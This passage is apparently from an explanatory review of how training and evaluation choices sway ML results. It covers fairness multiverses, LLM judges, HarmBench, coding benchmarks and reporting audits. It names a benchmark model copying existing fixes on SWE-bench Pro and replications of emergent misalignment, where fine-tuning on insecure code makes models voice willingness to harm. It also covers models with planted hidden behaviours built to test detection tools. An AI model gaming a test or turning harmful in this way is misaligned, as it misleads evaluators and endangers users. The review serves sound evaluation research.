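Surprisingly, the split matters more than the type of model, perhaps partly because some groups are so small. The score depends on the two most extreme of nine racial groups, and the smallest group makes up 0.01% of the data. If a test set contains only a few people from that group, their rates can easily be 0% or 100%. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five seeds and found similar importances. A single freak split therefore can't explain the result, but the repeats don't fully separate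 the effect of stratification from chance differences in which few people land in the test set. If each way of splitting produced one test set per seed, the four test sets could give different fairness scores by chance under every seed.

The importances come from a random forest, so they may understate interactions, as Rewolinski and colleagues (a team that includes Simson and Kern) later warned. The main interaction already ranks second, and a correction would probably raise its share. Simson and colleagues also found that a random 1% of the universes, about 600, was enough to identify the important decisions. Importances from such samples had an average correlation of 0.996 with the full results, but the average rank correlation was only 0.53 because small samples put the many unimportant decisions in the wrong order.

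In a second study, Simson and colleagues changed only how they evaluated each trained model. They could compare all the racial groups or merge the minorities into one group, keep small groups or drop them, and use the full test set or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens only. These choices gave 28 evaluations per model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest fairness scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical spread of scores got 0.638 under the original evaluation and 0, which is perfectly fair, under another.

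A developer could exploit this by running all 28 evaluations and publishing only the best result, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking". Suppose a model correctly labels 60% of insured people in the majority group and 58% of those in all the minorities together, but neither of the two insured people in the smallest group. Comparing every group gives a gap of at least 0.60, while merging the minorities reduces it to 0.02 without changing the model or the name of the metric. Regulators or customers can ask for the full distribution of scores, which is easy to produce because nobody has to retrain the model.

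The 94.5% shows how much room there is for abuse rather than how far careful evaluators would disagree. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage some of the options, such as dropping minorities from the test set, but included them because published studies use them. Measuring fairness in Los Angeles also answers a different question from measuring it in the whole sample. Small groups probably inflate the spread too, especially in the regional subsets. Simson and colleagues studied a single prediction task and don't claim that the same decisions would matter most elsewhere.

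### One political finding in 960 analyses

Researchers also use machine learning as a measuring tool, so their choice of algorithm can affect claims about the subject they are studying. In 2025, Birkenmaier and Lechner studied how German politicians present themselves in speeches, social media posts and interviews. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to identify sentences that signal communion, meaning warmth and concern for others. Politicians from left-leaning parties used more of these sentences.

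In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reanalysed this finding in 960 ways. They classified the sentences with support vector machines, with three smaller language models fine-tuned for the task, or with four large language models that they prompted on their own hardware. They also varied the training data, the wording of the prompts, the sample of sentences and the final statistical test.

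Most of the estimates were in the same direction as the original. However, a sample of 300 sentences from each of seven parties gave mostly inconclusive results, meaning that the 95% interval included zero. Wider intervals are expected with only 2,100 sentences instead of 15,000. The choice of algorithm had a more worrying effect, because two of the large models, Gemma3 and LLaMA3, consistently gave much lower estimates than the rest.

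Failed classifications explain part of the variation. The large model Teuken gave no usable answer for more than half of the sentences, and one of the fine-tuned models failed completely in 36 analyses. The failures were also spread unevenly between parties, which can bias the comparison between left and right, and ignoring the failures doesn't remove that bias. The older support vector machines classified every sentence and performed about as well as several of the newer methods. Linde and colleagues think support vector machines alone could have led to the original conclusion.

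Linde and colleagues didn't rerun DeepSeek-V3, arguing that results from models hosted by outside companies are not reproducible. The multiverse therefore doesn't contain the original analysis and can't show whether DeepSeek-V3 was an unusual choice. Support vector machines account for 384 of the 960 analyses because the researchers listed 16 ways to set them up, so "most estimates" gives them more weight than any other approach. The two statistical tests estimate different quantities, so the researchers plotted the results separately and avoided the common mistake of pooling them.

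### Emergent misalignment under different training settings

Safety researchers have tested some of their field's findings in a similar way. One is emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model then expressed a willingness to harm people when answering unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, varying the seed, the length of training and the subject of the training data, and for GPT-4o also the learning rate.

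Betley's team also had some freedom in choosing the original questions. They featured eight that they had picked for their interesting answers, and the model gave misaligned answers to these 20% of the time, compared with 6% for 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein instead wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score each completion from 0 to 10. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then took the difference between the two scores, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behaviour.

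The effect reappeared in GPT-4o. Among the open models, which had between 4 and 671 billion weights, five showed a significant effect with at least one seed:

| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 points (p < 0.001) | 4.42 points (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 points (p < 0.001) | 1.21 points (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 points (p = 0.051) | 2.06 points (p < 0.001) |
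| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 points (p = 0.205) | 2.29 points (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 points (p = 0.192) | 1.00 points (p < 0.001) |

Schreiber and Goldstein count an effect as consistent only if it is significant with both seeds, so they report it in 2 of 12 models. Llama-3.1-70B missed that standard by 0.001. If each model's two p-values are combined using Stouffer's method, five models fall below 0.01, so "5 of 12" would be just as defensible. Neither count is strong evidence of how often a new seed would produce the effect, since there were only two seeds per model.

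Training length mattered a great deal. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the insecure coding task. They conclude that the misalignment comes from overtraining and that stopping early usually avoids it. But they counted a copy as safe if its p-value was 0.05 or more, which can also happen when the misalignment is real but small. Choosing the latest copy that passes also favours copies that passed by chance.

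OpenAI doesn't release intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default, the only reduced rate they tried. The effect shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

The case for early stopping was weaker when the models were trained on reckless medical advice instead. All 12 models tested became misaligned, and none could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. This may be partly because the misalignment test includes sentences about harm and safety, so it overlaps with what the medical examples taught directly. Truthfulness on a separate test is a better sign of a broad change, and it declined in 7 of the 12 models.

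This is a set of sweeps around one recipe, not a full multiverse. Every open model was trained with the same LoRA rank and batch size, and its learning rate was set by a rule of thumb. The consistent effects appeared only in models with more than 200 billion weights, but Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that differences between model families, rather than size, may explain this. On this evidence, training on insecure code does cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and a few large open models, but not in language models generally.

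### Models with planted behaviours

Training choices can also change how well a safety tool appears to work. To test tools that look for hidden behaviour inside a model, researchers plant a behaviour and see whether the tools find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 models with planted behaviours from two small base models of about a billion weights each. The behaviours were harmless: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

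Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods. Six added the behaviour to a finished model through example conversations, written documents or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh put the behaviour into the original training data, which is closer to how a model might acquire an unwanted behaviour by accident. A stronger behaviour is easier to detect, so they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

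The tools' success still varied widely with the training method. The more realistic seventh method often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. Otherwise, no method was consistently easy or hard across behaviours, tools and base models. Matching the behaviours required different learning rates and amounts of data, which may explain some of the differences between methods. Even so, a tool that succeeds on a model trained in one way may fail on another that behaves almost identically. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore proposes that researchers check such models against several criteria before using them, including how natural their internal activity looks.

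## Experiments that vary the evaluation and keep the model fixed

The same trained model can get very different scores depending on how someone tests it. The evaluator writes the prompts, sets the temperature and other sampling settings, and decides which tools and how much computing the model may use. If there is no answer key, the evaluator also needs a judge, usually another language model, along with instructions for the judge and a rule for combining its verdicts into a total score. Simson and colleagues found that such choices could move a fairness score across almost its entire range, and researchers have since run similar experiments on language models.

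Many of these experiments use a factorial design, which runs every combination of the options, as a full hyperparameter grid does. Three choices with two options each give eight setups, a small multiverse that needs no retraining. If only the judging varies, the researcher can also keep the model's answers fixed, so any change in the score must come from the judging. If the prompts, tools or hardware vary, only the weights stay the same, and the model has to answer again each time.

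### Eight setups for one judge

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, kept the answers fixed. The experiment used 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult requests, with one answer to each from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged which answer was better, under instructions that varied in three ways:

- The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own, which include helpfulness, relevance and concision, or a set that put accuracy first.
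- The judge either reasoned before giving its verdict or returned only a label.
- The prompt either gave no context or described the request as a coding task.

On one day in October 2026, Yorke ran all eight setups twice and the default setup a third time, for a total of 17 runs. All runs used temperature zero and the same version of GPT-4.1. The judge received each pair of answers in both orders and each time returned one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one model to a clear win for the other. Yorke coded these from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. The total score runs from 0 to 100, where 50 means the models are level.

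The three runs of the default setup scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, so an unchanged rerun moved the total by about one point, but 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between one run and another. The total changed little because these changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 against it.

Changing the instructions caused further disagreement:

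| Change from the default setup | Change in total score | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
| Accuracy first and label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 35.0 points |

Putting accuracy first barely changed the total but changed more verdicts than a rerun did. The label-only setup changed both the total and the verdicts. It reversed the winner on only 4.0% of prompts but raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. The setup also left out the instructions to write a reference answer and to correct mistakes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those instructions from that of reasoning first.

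Of the 496 prompts with complete results, 131 (26.4%) kept the same outcome in all 17 runs. Yorke chose two models that performed almost equally, which makes changes more common than they would be between a strong model and a weak one. When the default judge returned no preference in one run, 43.4% of outcomes changed between the other two runs, compared with about 5% when it returned a strong preference.

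Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found less disagreement than Yorke did. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Yorke suggests several reasons for the difference, including that the models were closely matched and that each of Yorke's outcomes combines two verdicts.

### Subtracting rerun disagreement

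The label-only and default setups disagreed on 41.6% of prompts, but some of those prompts would have changed outcome even with identical instructions. Yorke therefore subtracts the average disagreement that each setup has with itself. If *F(c, d)* is the share of prompts on which a run of setup *c* differs from a run of setup *d*, the excess is

*F(c, d) − ½[F(c, c) + F(d, d)]*

where *F(c, c)* compares separate runs of the same setup. Two runs of the default setup disagreed on 21.2% of prompts and two label-only runs on 5.6%. Half the sum is 13.4, and 41.6 − 13.4 gives the excess of 28.2 points.

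For example, suppose the default setup gives a win on 60% of runs and a tie on 40% for a single prompt. Two default runs then disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. If another setup has the same 60–40 split, it also disagrees with the default 48% of the time, and the excess is zero. If the other setup always gives a tie, it disagrees with the default 60% of the time and never with itself. The excess is then 60 − ½(48 + 0), or 36 points.

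In general, let *pₖ* and *qₖ* be the probabilities that the two setups give outcome *k*. Independent runs of the two setups disagree with probability 1 − Σ*pₖqₖ*, while two runs of the first disagree with probability 1 − Σ*pₖ*². Putting these into the formula gives an expected excess of

*½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²*

The excess is zero only if both setups have the same probabilities, so it isn't the share of prompts on which they usually disagree. For instance, a setup that always gives a win has an excess of 16 points over the 60–40 default, although both usually give a win. Part of the 28.2 points may therefore come from the label-only judge being more consistent. Yorke counts that as a real effect of the instructions, and also reports that subtracting only the default setup's rerun disagreement leaves an excess of 20.5 points.

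### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Temperature zero removes the random choice of tokens, so the same request should get the same answer, but small rounding errors can change which token is most likely. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it would round 100.4 down twice. It would calculate 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101.

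Rounding can make a model's answers vary between runs when the computer adds the same numbers in a different order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a company hosting a model processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the software splits up its sums. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. This explanation comes from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which calls varying load the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent answers (quoted in Willison, 2025).

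The errors are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. A judge that writes several paragraphs has many more chances to diverge than one that writes only a label. That could help explain why 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun in Yorke's setups that reasoned first, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% in the label-only setups. But neither Yorke nor Ayyagari tested the cause, and Ayyagari lists other possible causes, such as hardware changes.

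Requesting a fixed version of a model prevents unexpected changes from updates but doesn't keep the batch constant. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can control the batch, though they should also keep the hardware the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that reproducibility varied with the type and number of graphics processors as well as with batch size.

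### Twelve prompts for judging harm

HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests, and its main result is the share of responses that a judge labels harmful. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected responses from six models to 400 requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them with 12 different prompts, producing 28,812 judgments.

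Zhang wrote 12 prompts for the judge, three for each combination of two choices. The prompt told the judge either to check each claim in a response separately or to assess the response as a whole, and it either cast the judge as an expert or simply described the task. All 12 prompts defined a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information that would enable the behaviour in question.

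| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

DeepSeek V3's rate moved by 24.2 points, and wording alone could move it by 20.1. Two prompts both asked for a claim-by-claim check by an expert. The one that called the judge "an expert in AI safety assessment" gave a rate of 13.3%, while the one that called it "a seasoned content safety specialist" gave 33.3%. The prompts differed in other words too, so it isn't clear which phrase made the judge stricter. Zhang ran each prompt only once and couldn't subtract the disagreement between reruns, but random changes in verdicts tend to cancel out in a total and are unlikely to explain a 20-point shift.

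Most of the variation came from copyright requests, whose harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, so they can shift the overall rate by almost 10 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, or about 12 points. Zhang thinks the judgments vary because it is debatable whether a response such as a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The shared definition may not help much, since "actionable information" doesn't describe song lyrics well. Someone who cares mainly about weapons or cybercrime could leave copyright out and get a much more stable result.

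### Computing resources in coding tests

In a coding test, the model often works as an agent that runs commands, installs software and tries out its own programs, so the computer it works on is part of the test. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported how much that computer can affect the results. The company ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands. It changed only the limits on resources such as memory and kept the same tasks and harness (the software that connects the model to the computer).

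The experiment compared six resource settings. The strictest enforced the benchmark's recommended resources for each task exactly and stopped the task as soon as the agent exceeded them. The next four allowed increasing headroom, and the last had no cap. The success rate was 6 points higher without a cap than at the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

Extra resources helped in two ways. Tripling the recommended amount cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't change significantly (p = 0.40), because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which uses up the memory under a tight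 limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

The six points are large compared with the differences between leading entries. In a top ten published by Snorkel AI, scores on the same benchmark ran from 77.3% to 84.7%, and no entry was more than 2 points behind the one above it. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads smaller than 3 points unless they know the setups matched.

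The effect of extra memory depends on the benchmark. When Anthropic gave agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, which involve fixing bugs in real software and need less memory, the score rose by only 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction in several of Anthropic's own models, but the company hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing both the memory and the time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by about 5 to 10 points across models. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that agents solved reliably once they had enough time.

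Chance adds to these differences. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on a version of SWE-bench and found that a score based on one attempt per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. A developer who runs a rival's model once on a different computer could therefore measure a gap of several points between two equally good models.

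The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the Laguna coding models with other models mostly by using scores from those models' developers' announcements, to avoid any bias from its own test setup. Using published scores protects rival models from a badly configured test, but the compared scores then come from different harnesses and possibly different computers.

### Rankings and absolute rates

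Zhang's 12 prompts changed the models' harmful rates much more than their ranking. The average Kendall's tau between two prompts was 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed places. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt. But if a regulator required a rate below 20%, DeepSeek V3 would pass under three prompts and fail under the other nine.

Coding benchmarks show the same pattern. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the rankings of 19 agents before and after the corrections had a correlation of 0.958.

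As with tuning on a test set, models that are far apart tend to keep their order, but the gaps between them can change. Zhang's prompts didn't affect the models equally. GPT-4.1's harmful rate was 1.6 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6's under one prompt and 16.7 points below it under another, so how much safer GPT-4.1 appeared depended heavily on the prompt.

Models with similar rates can rank in a different order when the prompt changes. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times, and in 83.6% of the samples, whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked as safer depended on the prompt. Zhang describes MiniMax M2's rank as the safest model as stable, but in 51.5% of the samples, whether it ranked as safer than GPT-4.1 depended on the prompt.

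Positions on a long leaderboard are fragile for the same reason. Yorke used Arena-Hard's own scoring method to compare GPT-4.1 mini with 27 other models. The three unchanged runs placed it 11th, 7th and 11th of 28, because several models were within about two points of it. A ranking can also be stable across runs but specific to one judge. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put the same models in the top places in all ten runs, but when a Claude Sonnet model judged the same answers, 18% to 29% of the pairs of models came out in the opposite order.

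How stable a result needs to be depends on the decision. A company choosing between two models only needs to know which is better, so it can tolerate a judge that is too strict with both. A company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs the rate itself, as does anyone who wants to know how often an agent will finish a job unaided. They need a judge that agrees with people they trust and a test computer similar to the one they will use. To measure progress between years, a researcher has to run the old and new models under the same setup, or she may mistake a change of judge for a change in the models.

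Single verdicts matter when developers use judges to label which of two answers a model should learn to prefer, or to flag individual responses for a safety review. Yorke's total score was steady enough to compare two models, but rerunning the default setup to label training data would have changed the label for about a fifth of the prompts.

### Errors and defensible choices

These experiments can exaggerate researchers' real freedom if some options are worse than others. For example, Yorke's coding description was true of the 253 coding prompts but false of the 247 mathematics prompts, and most of the apparent sensitivity to this choice came from giving the judge false information. The excess disagreement was 5.5 points on the mathematics prompts and 2.2 on the coding prompts, where the confidence interval included zero.

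Rating scales can be wrong for a task too. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score texts on 16 scales that differed in range and in whether they allowed decimals or negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved about 20% of texts to a different category. Toxicity scores changed the most, especially when the scale included negative numbers. The models seemed to use 0 for "not toxic", but 0 is the midpoint of a scale from −5 to 5, so harmless comments counted as moderately toxic. A researcher who notices this should drop the scale instead of including its results alongside those from reasonable scales.

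An agent's tools can also make a test invalid. Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that one version of Claude Opus 4.8 had copied an existing fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. After the company hid each project's later history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Looking up a fix is sensible in ordinary work, but a score that includes copied fixes doesn't measure how well a model can solve new problems.

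Stopping an agent because of a momentary spike in memory is a fault in the test, and Anthropic found that tripling the limit removed most such failures without significantly changing the score. Above that level, the limit is a matter of choice, because different limits favor different styles of work, and either a tight or a generous one could be right for a particular user. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They also gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach.

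The best check on an LLM judge is to compare its verdicts with known answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 setups, combining ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge saw 600 difficult questions with the correct answers and decided whether another model's responses were right. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, so no setup was clearly faulty.

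The setups did make different kinds of mistakes. With the shortest prompts, 81.3% of the errors were wrong answers accepted as correct, compared with 52.4% for the longest prompts. If 3.5% of verdicts are wrong in both cases, the short prompt would raise the tested model's score by about 2.2 points and the long one by about 0.2. That bias is small, but it could decide a close comparison. The check would miss mistakes that nearly all the judges shared, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the setups agreed.

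Neither Yorke nor Zhang had such labels for the main results. The 24.2-point range on HarmBench may include judge prompts that most experts would reject after reading a sample of the verdicts. If so, the defensible range is narrower. Consistency can't replace this check, because a judge that returned a tie for every comparison would be perfectly consistent. Yorke's most consistent setup, which put accuracy first and output only a label, returned a tie on 52.7% of prompts.

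One of the few cases Yorke could verify was a programming problem that came with three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, and o3-mini's passed them all. In earlier runs in May 2026, the default judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win, while the judge with accuracy-first instructions chose o3-mini's program. When Yorke repeated the default setup in August, the default judge also chose o3-mini's program.

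## Audits of what papers report, and proposals for reporting

Readers can take a narrow search or an unusual test setup into account only if the paper describes it. To check how often papers do this, several teams have each read a set of papers and recorded which details each one gives.

### Three audits

Lee and colleagues, whose retuning experiments gave LoRA and nine variants nearly equal performance, also audited 64 papers that propose LoRA variants. They took 54 from major conferences and journals and added ten preprints. All 64 used plain LoRA as a baseline and tested their methods on text-generating language models. Lee and colleagues counted the learning rate or batch size as tuned only if the researchers had tried at least three values of it for both plain LoRA and their own method. For the rank, two values were enough.

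By this standard, 46 papers used a fixed learning rate, though these include some that tried two, such as the one that introduced LoRA-GA. Another 18 tuned the learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank. A paper counted as tuning even if it did so for only one combination of model and task. Many of the papers that tuned reported only their best result, so readers can't tell whether the search range was wide enough.

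Political scientists did a similar audit of their own field, also covering 64 papers. They searched three leading journals for articles from January 2016 to October 2021 that used machine-learning models with tunable hyperparameters. For each article, they recorded whether the text or appendix gave the final hyperparameter values and whether it explained how the researchers found them.

| | Explained the tuning | Did not explain the tuning |
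|---|---|---|
| Gave the values | 13 papers | 15 papers |
| Did not give the values | 2 papers | 34 papers |

In total, 36 papers reported no hyperparameter values and 49 did not describe how they were tuned. The auditors ignored replication code because reviewers don't normally look at it, so the code may contain some of the missing values.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, looked at how papers describe an evaluation rather than a hyperparameter search. They began after trying to work out why two reports' SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. Their pilot audit, from May 2026, covered the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older static benchmarks, such as the GSM8K mathematics problems. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five items, except the harness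 item for static benchmarks, which have no harness to describe.

| Item | Agent benchmarks, mean | Static benchmarks, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and computing environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings, such as temperature | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

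The harness item slightly raises the agent benchmarks' average, which would be 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the item lowers it. Cost makes the largest difference, because none of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the test.

One person did all the scoring for Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit of twelve papers, in a single pass, and some of the scores are hard to reconcile. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both state that the models always took the most likely token and had one attempt per task, but omit the seed, the date and the software that ran the open models. Yet SWE-bench got 0.5 for inference settings and AgentBench got 1. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores, and they don't claim that their sample represents the literature.

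Reporting is also incomplete when researchers use language models to measure social concepts. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 in which researchers prompted a model to do this, for a total of 50 tasks. Only four of the 27 explained how the researchers turned the model's free text into a number or category. Six of the 27 reported no check on the measurements for at least one task.

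### What an audit can't establish

None of these counts measures how many results are wrong. A researcher may have tuned her baseline carefully without reporting the details, and, as the political scientists stressed, a paper without hyperparameter values may still be correct. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the twelve papers, and every zero they gave was for an omission. Conversely, a paper can fully describe a search that covered only three badly chosen learning rates. Lee and colleagues know more about the results in their field because they retuned some of the methods, but they can't say which gains in the remaining papers would disappear with retuning.

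Researchers can sometimes estimate how much tuning a paper did not report. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) ran random hyperparameter searches for BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage of text. The original BiDAF paper did not describe how the model was tuned. An average random search needed 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor, to match the published score. They concluded that the original team had probably combined experience with extensive tuning. The estimate depends on the ranges they searched, so a team that already knew where to look might have needed far fewer trials.

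### What to report

Dodge and colleagues also checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. While 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the bounds of the search. The best values let someone repeat the winning run, but not judge the search behind it. For that, a reader needs the following for every method in the comparison:

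- the search space, with the range and scale of each hyperparameter and any earlier ranges the researchers tried
- the tuning budget, in trials and computing time
- the selection rule, meaning which score decided the winner and on which data
- the number of failed runs and how the researchers counted them
- the number of seeds, what they controlled, and whether the final runs used different seeds from the search

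Unequal numbers of tuning trials cast doubt on a result only if the winning method had more. Dodge and colleagues point out that equal numbers aren't necessarily fair either, because researchers may have spent years narrowing the search ranges for a popular method, and nobody can count that effort.

The selection rule matters because some published scores come from tuning on the test set. A researcher who knows that a score was obtained this way can tune her own model the same way when comparing against it, and Fregonara and colleagues think such a comparison can be meaningful.

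### Tuning curves

Dodge and colleagues proposed a graph, called a tuning curve, that shows the effect of the tuning budget without any extra training. It plots the expected validation score of the best of *n* random trials, for every *n* up to the number of trials the researcher ran.

Let *V* be the score of one randomly chosen configuration. As in the earlier calculation of the expected maximum, the best of *n* independent trials follows the rule

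*P(best ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ*

Here the observed scores take the place of the bell curve. Suppose a researcher ran *B* trials and sorted the scores from lowest, *v₁*, to highest, *v_B*. A fraction *i/B* of them are at or below *vᵢ*, so the estimated probability that the best of *n* draws is at most *vᵢ* is *(i/B)ⁿ*. Subtracting the same quantity for the next lower score gives the probability that the best is exactly *vᵢ*. The expected best score is then

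*E(n) = Σ vᵢ · [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]*

If four trials score 70, 72, 75 and 80, then for *n* = 1 each score has a weight of 1/4, and the result is their average, 74.25. For *n* = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the result is 76.31. The top score gets 7/16 because 7 of the 16 possible ordered pairs contain it.

The calculation should include failed runs. If a fifth trial had diverged and scored 10, the expected score would be 61.4 for one trial and 73.0 for two. A researcher who dropped that trial without saying so would make the method look much safer for someone who can run only one or two trials.

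The curves of two methods can cross. On a task with five grades of sentiment, Dodge and colleagues found that logistic regression, a simple classifier, had higher expected accuracy than a convolutional neural network for budgets of up to about ten trials, but lower expected accuracy for larger budgets. Of three ways of representing words for a related task, the simplest was best for budgets under two hours, and the one that needed the most computation was best for budgets of around ten days. Reporting only the winner after a long search would therefore mislead readers with much smaller budgets.

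### Bias and confidence bands

The formula draws scores with replacement, which means that it can pick the same trial twice. This happens in 4 of the 16 pairs in the example. A second copy of a trial can't improve on the first, so the estimate tends to be too low. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved this and proposed averaging the best score over every set of *n* different trials instead. The two methods give these results for the four scores:

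| Trials, *n* | With replacement | Without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.25 | 74.25 |
| 2 | 76.31 | 77.00 |
| 3 | 77.48 | 78.75 |
| 4 | 78.22 | 80.00 |

Tang and colleagues showed that the bias could reverse a ranking. In simulations based on real searches, an LSTM was better than a simpler network for budgets of 20 to 25 trials, but the average estimate with replacement put the simpler network ahead. They also tested the usual way of computing a margin of error, by resampling the observed trials many times. At a budget of 20 trials, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

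Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They accepted that their formula was biased but showed that the unbiased one varies more from search to search. They ran 100 trials for each of two text classifiers, then repeatedly drew sets of 15 to 30 trials and used each formula to compare the classifiers. The unbiased formula ranked the worse classifier first more often. However, they made this comparison only at the full budget, which is probably the least favourable point for the unbiased estimate, since there it is just the highest observed score, like the 80 in the table.

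Neither formula warns the reader when there are too few trials. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two sets of 25 trials from the same search records. In one set, the LSTM eventually overtook the simpler network, and in the other it never did. They solved this problem by putting a confidence band around the whole curve:

1. Use the ranked scores to find upper and lower limits for *P(V ≤ v)* that hold for every *v* at once with the chosen confidence.
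2. Raise both limits to the power *n*, which gives limits for the best of *n* trials.
3. Find the score at which each limit reaches one half. These two scores bound the median, the score that half of all searches with *n* trials would beat.

They prefer the median to the mean because a rare extreme score can move the mean a long way. The band has exactly the stated confidence for any distribution shape, as long as the scores are continuous and come from independent random trials. This guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a search that uses earlier results to choose the next configuration.

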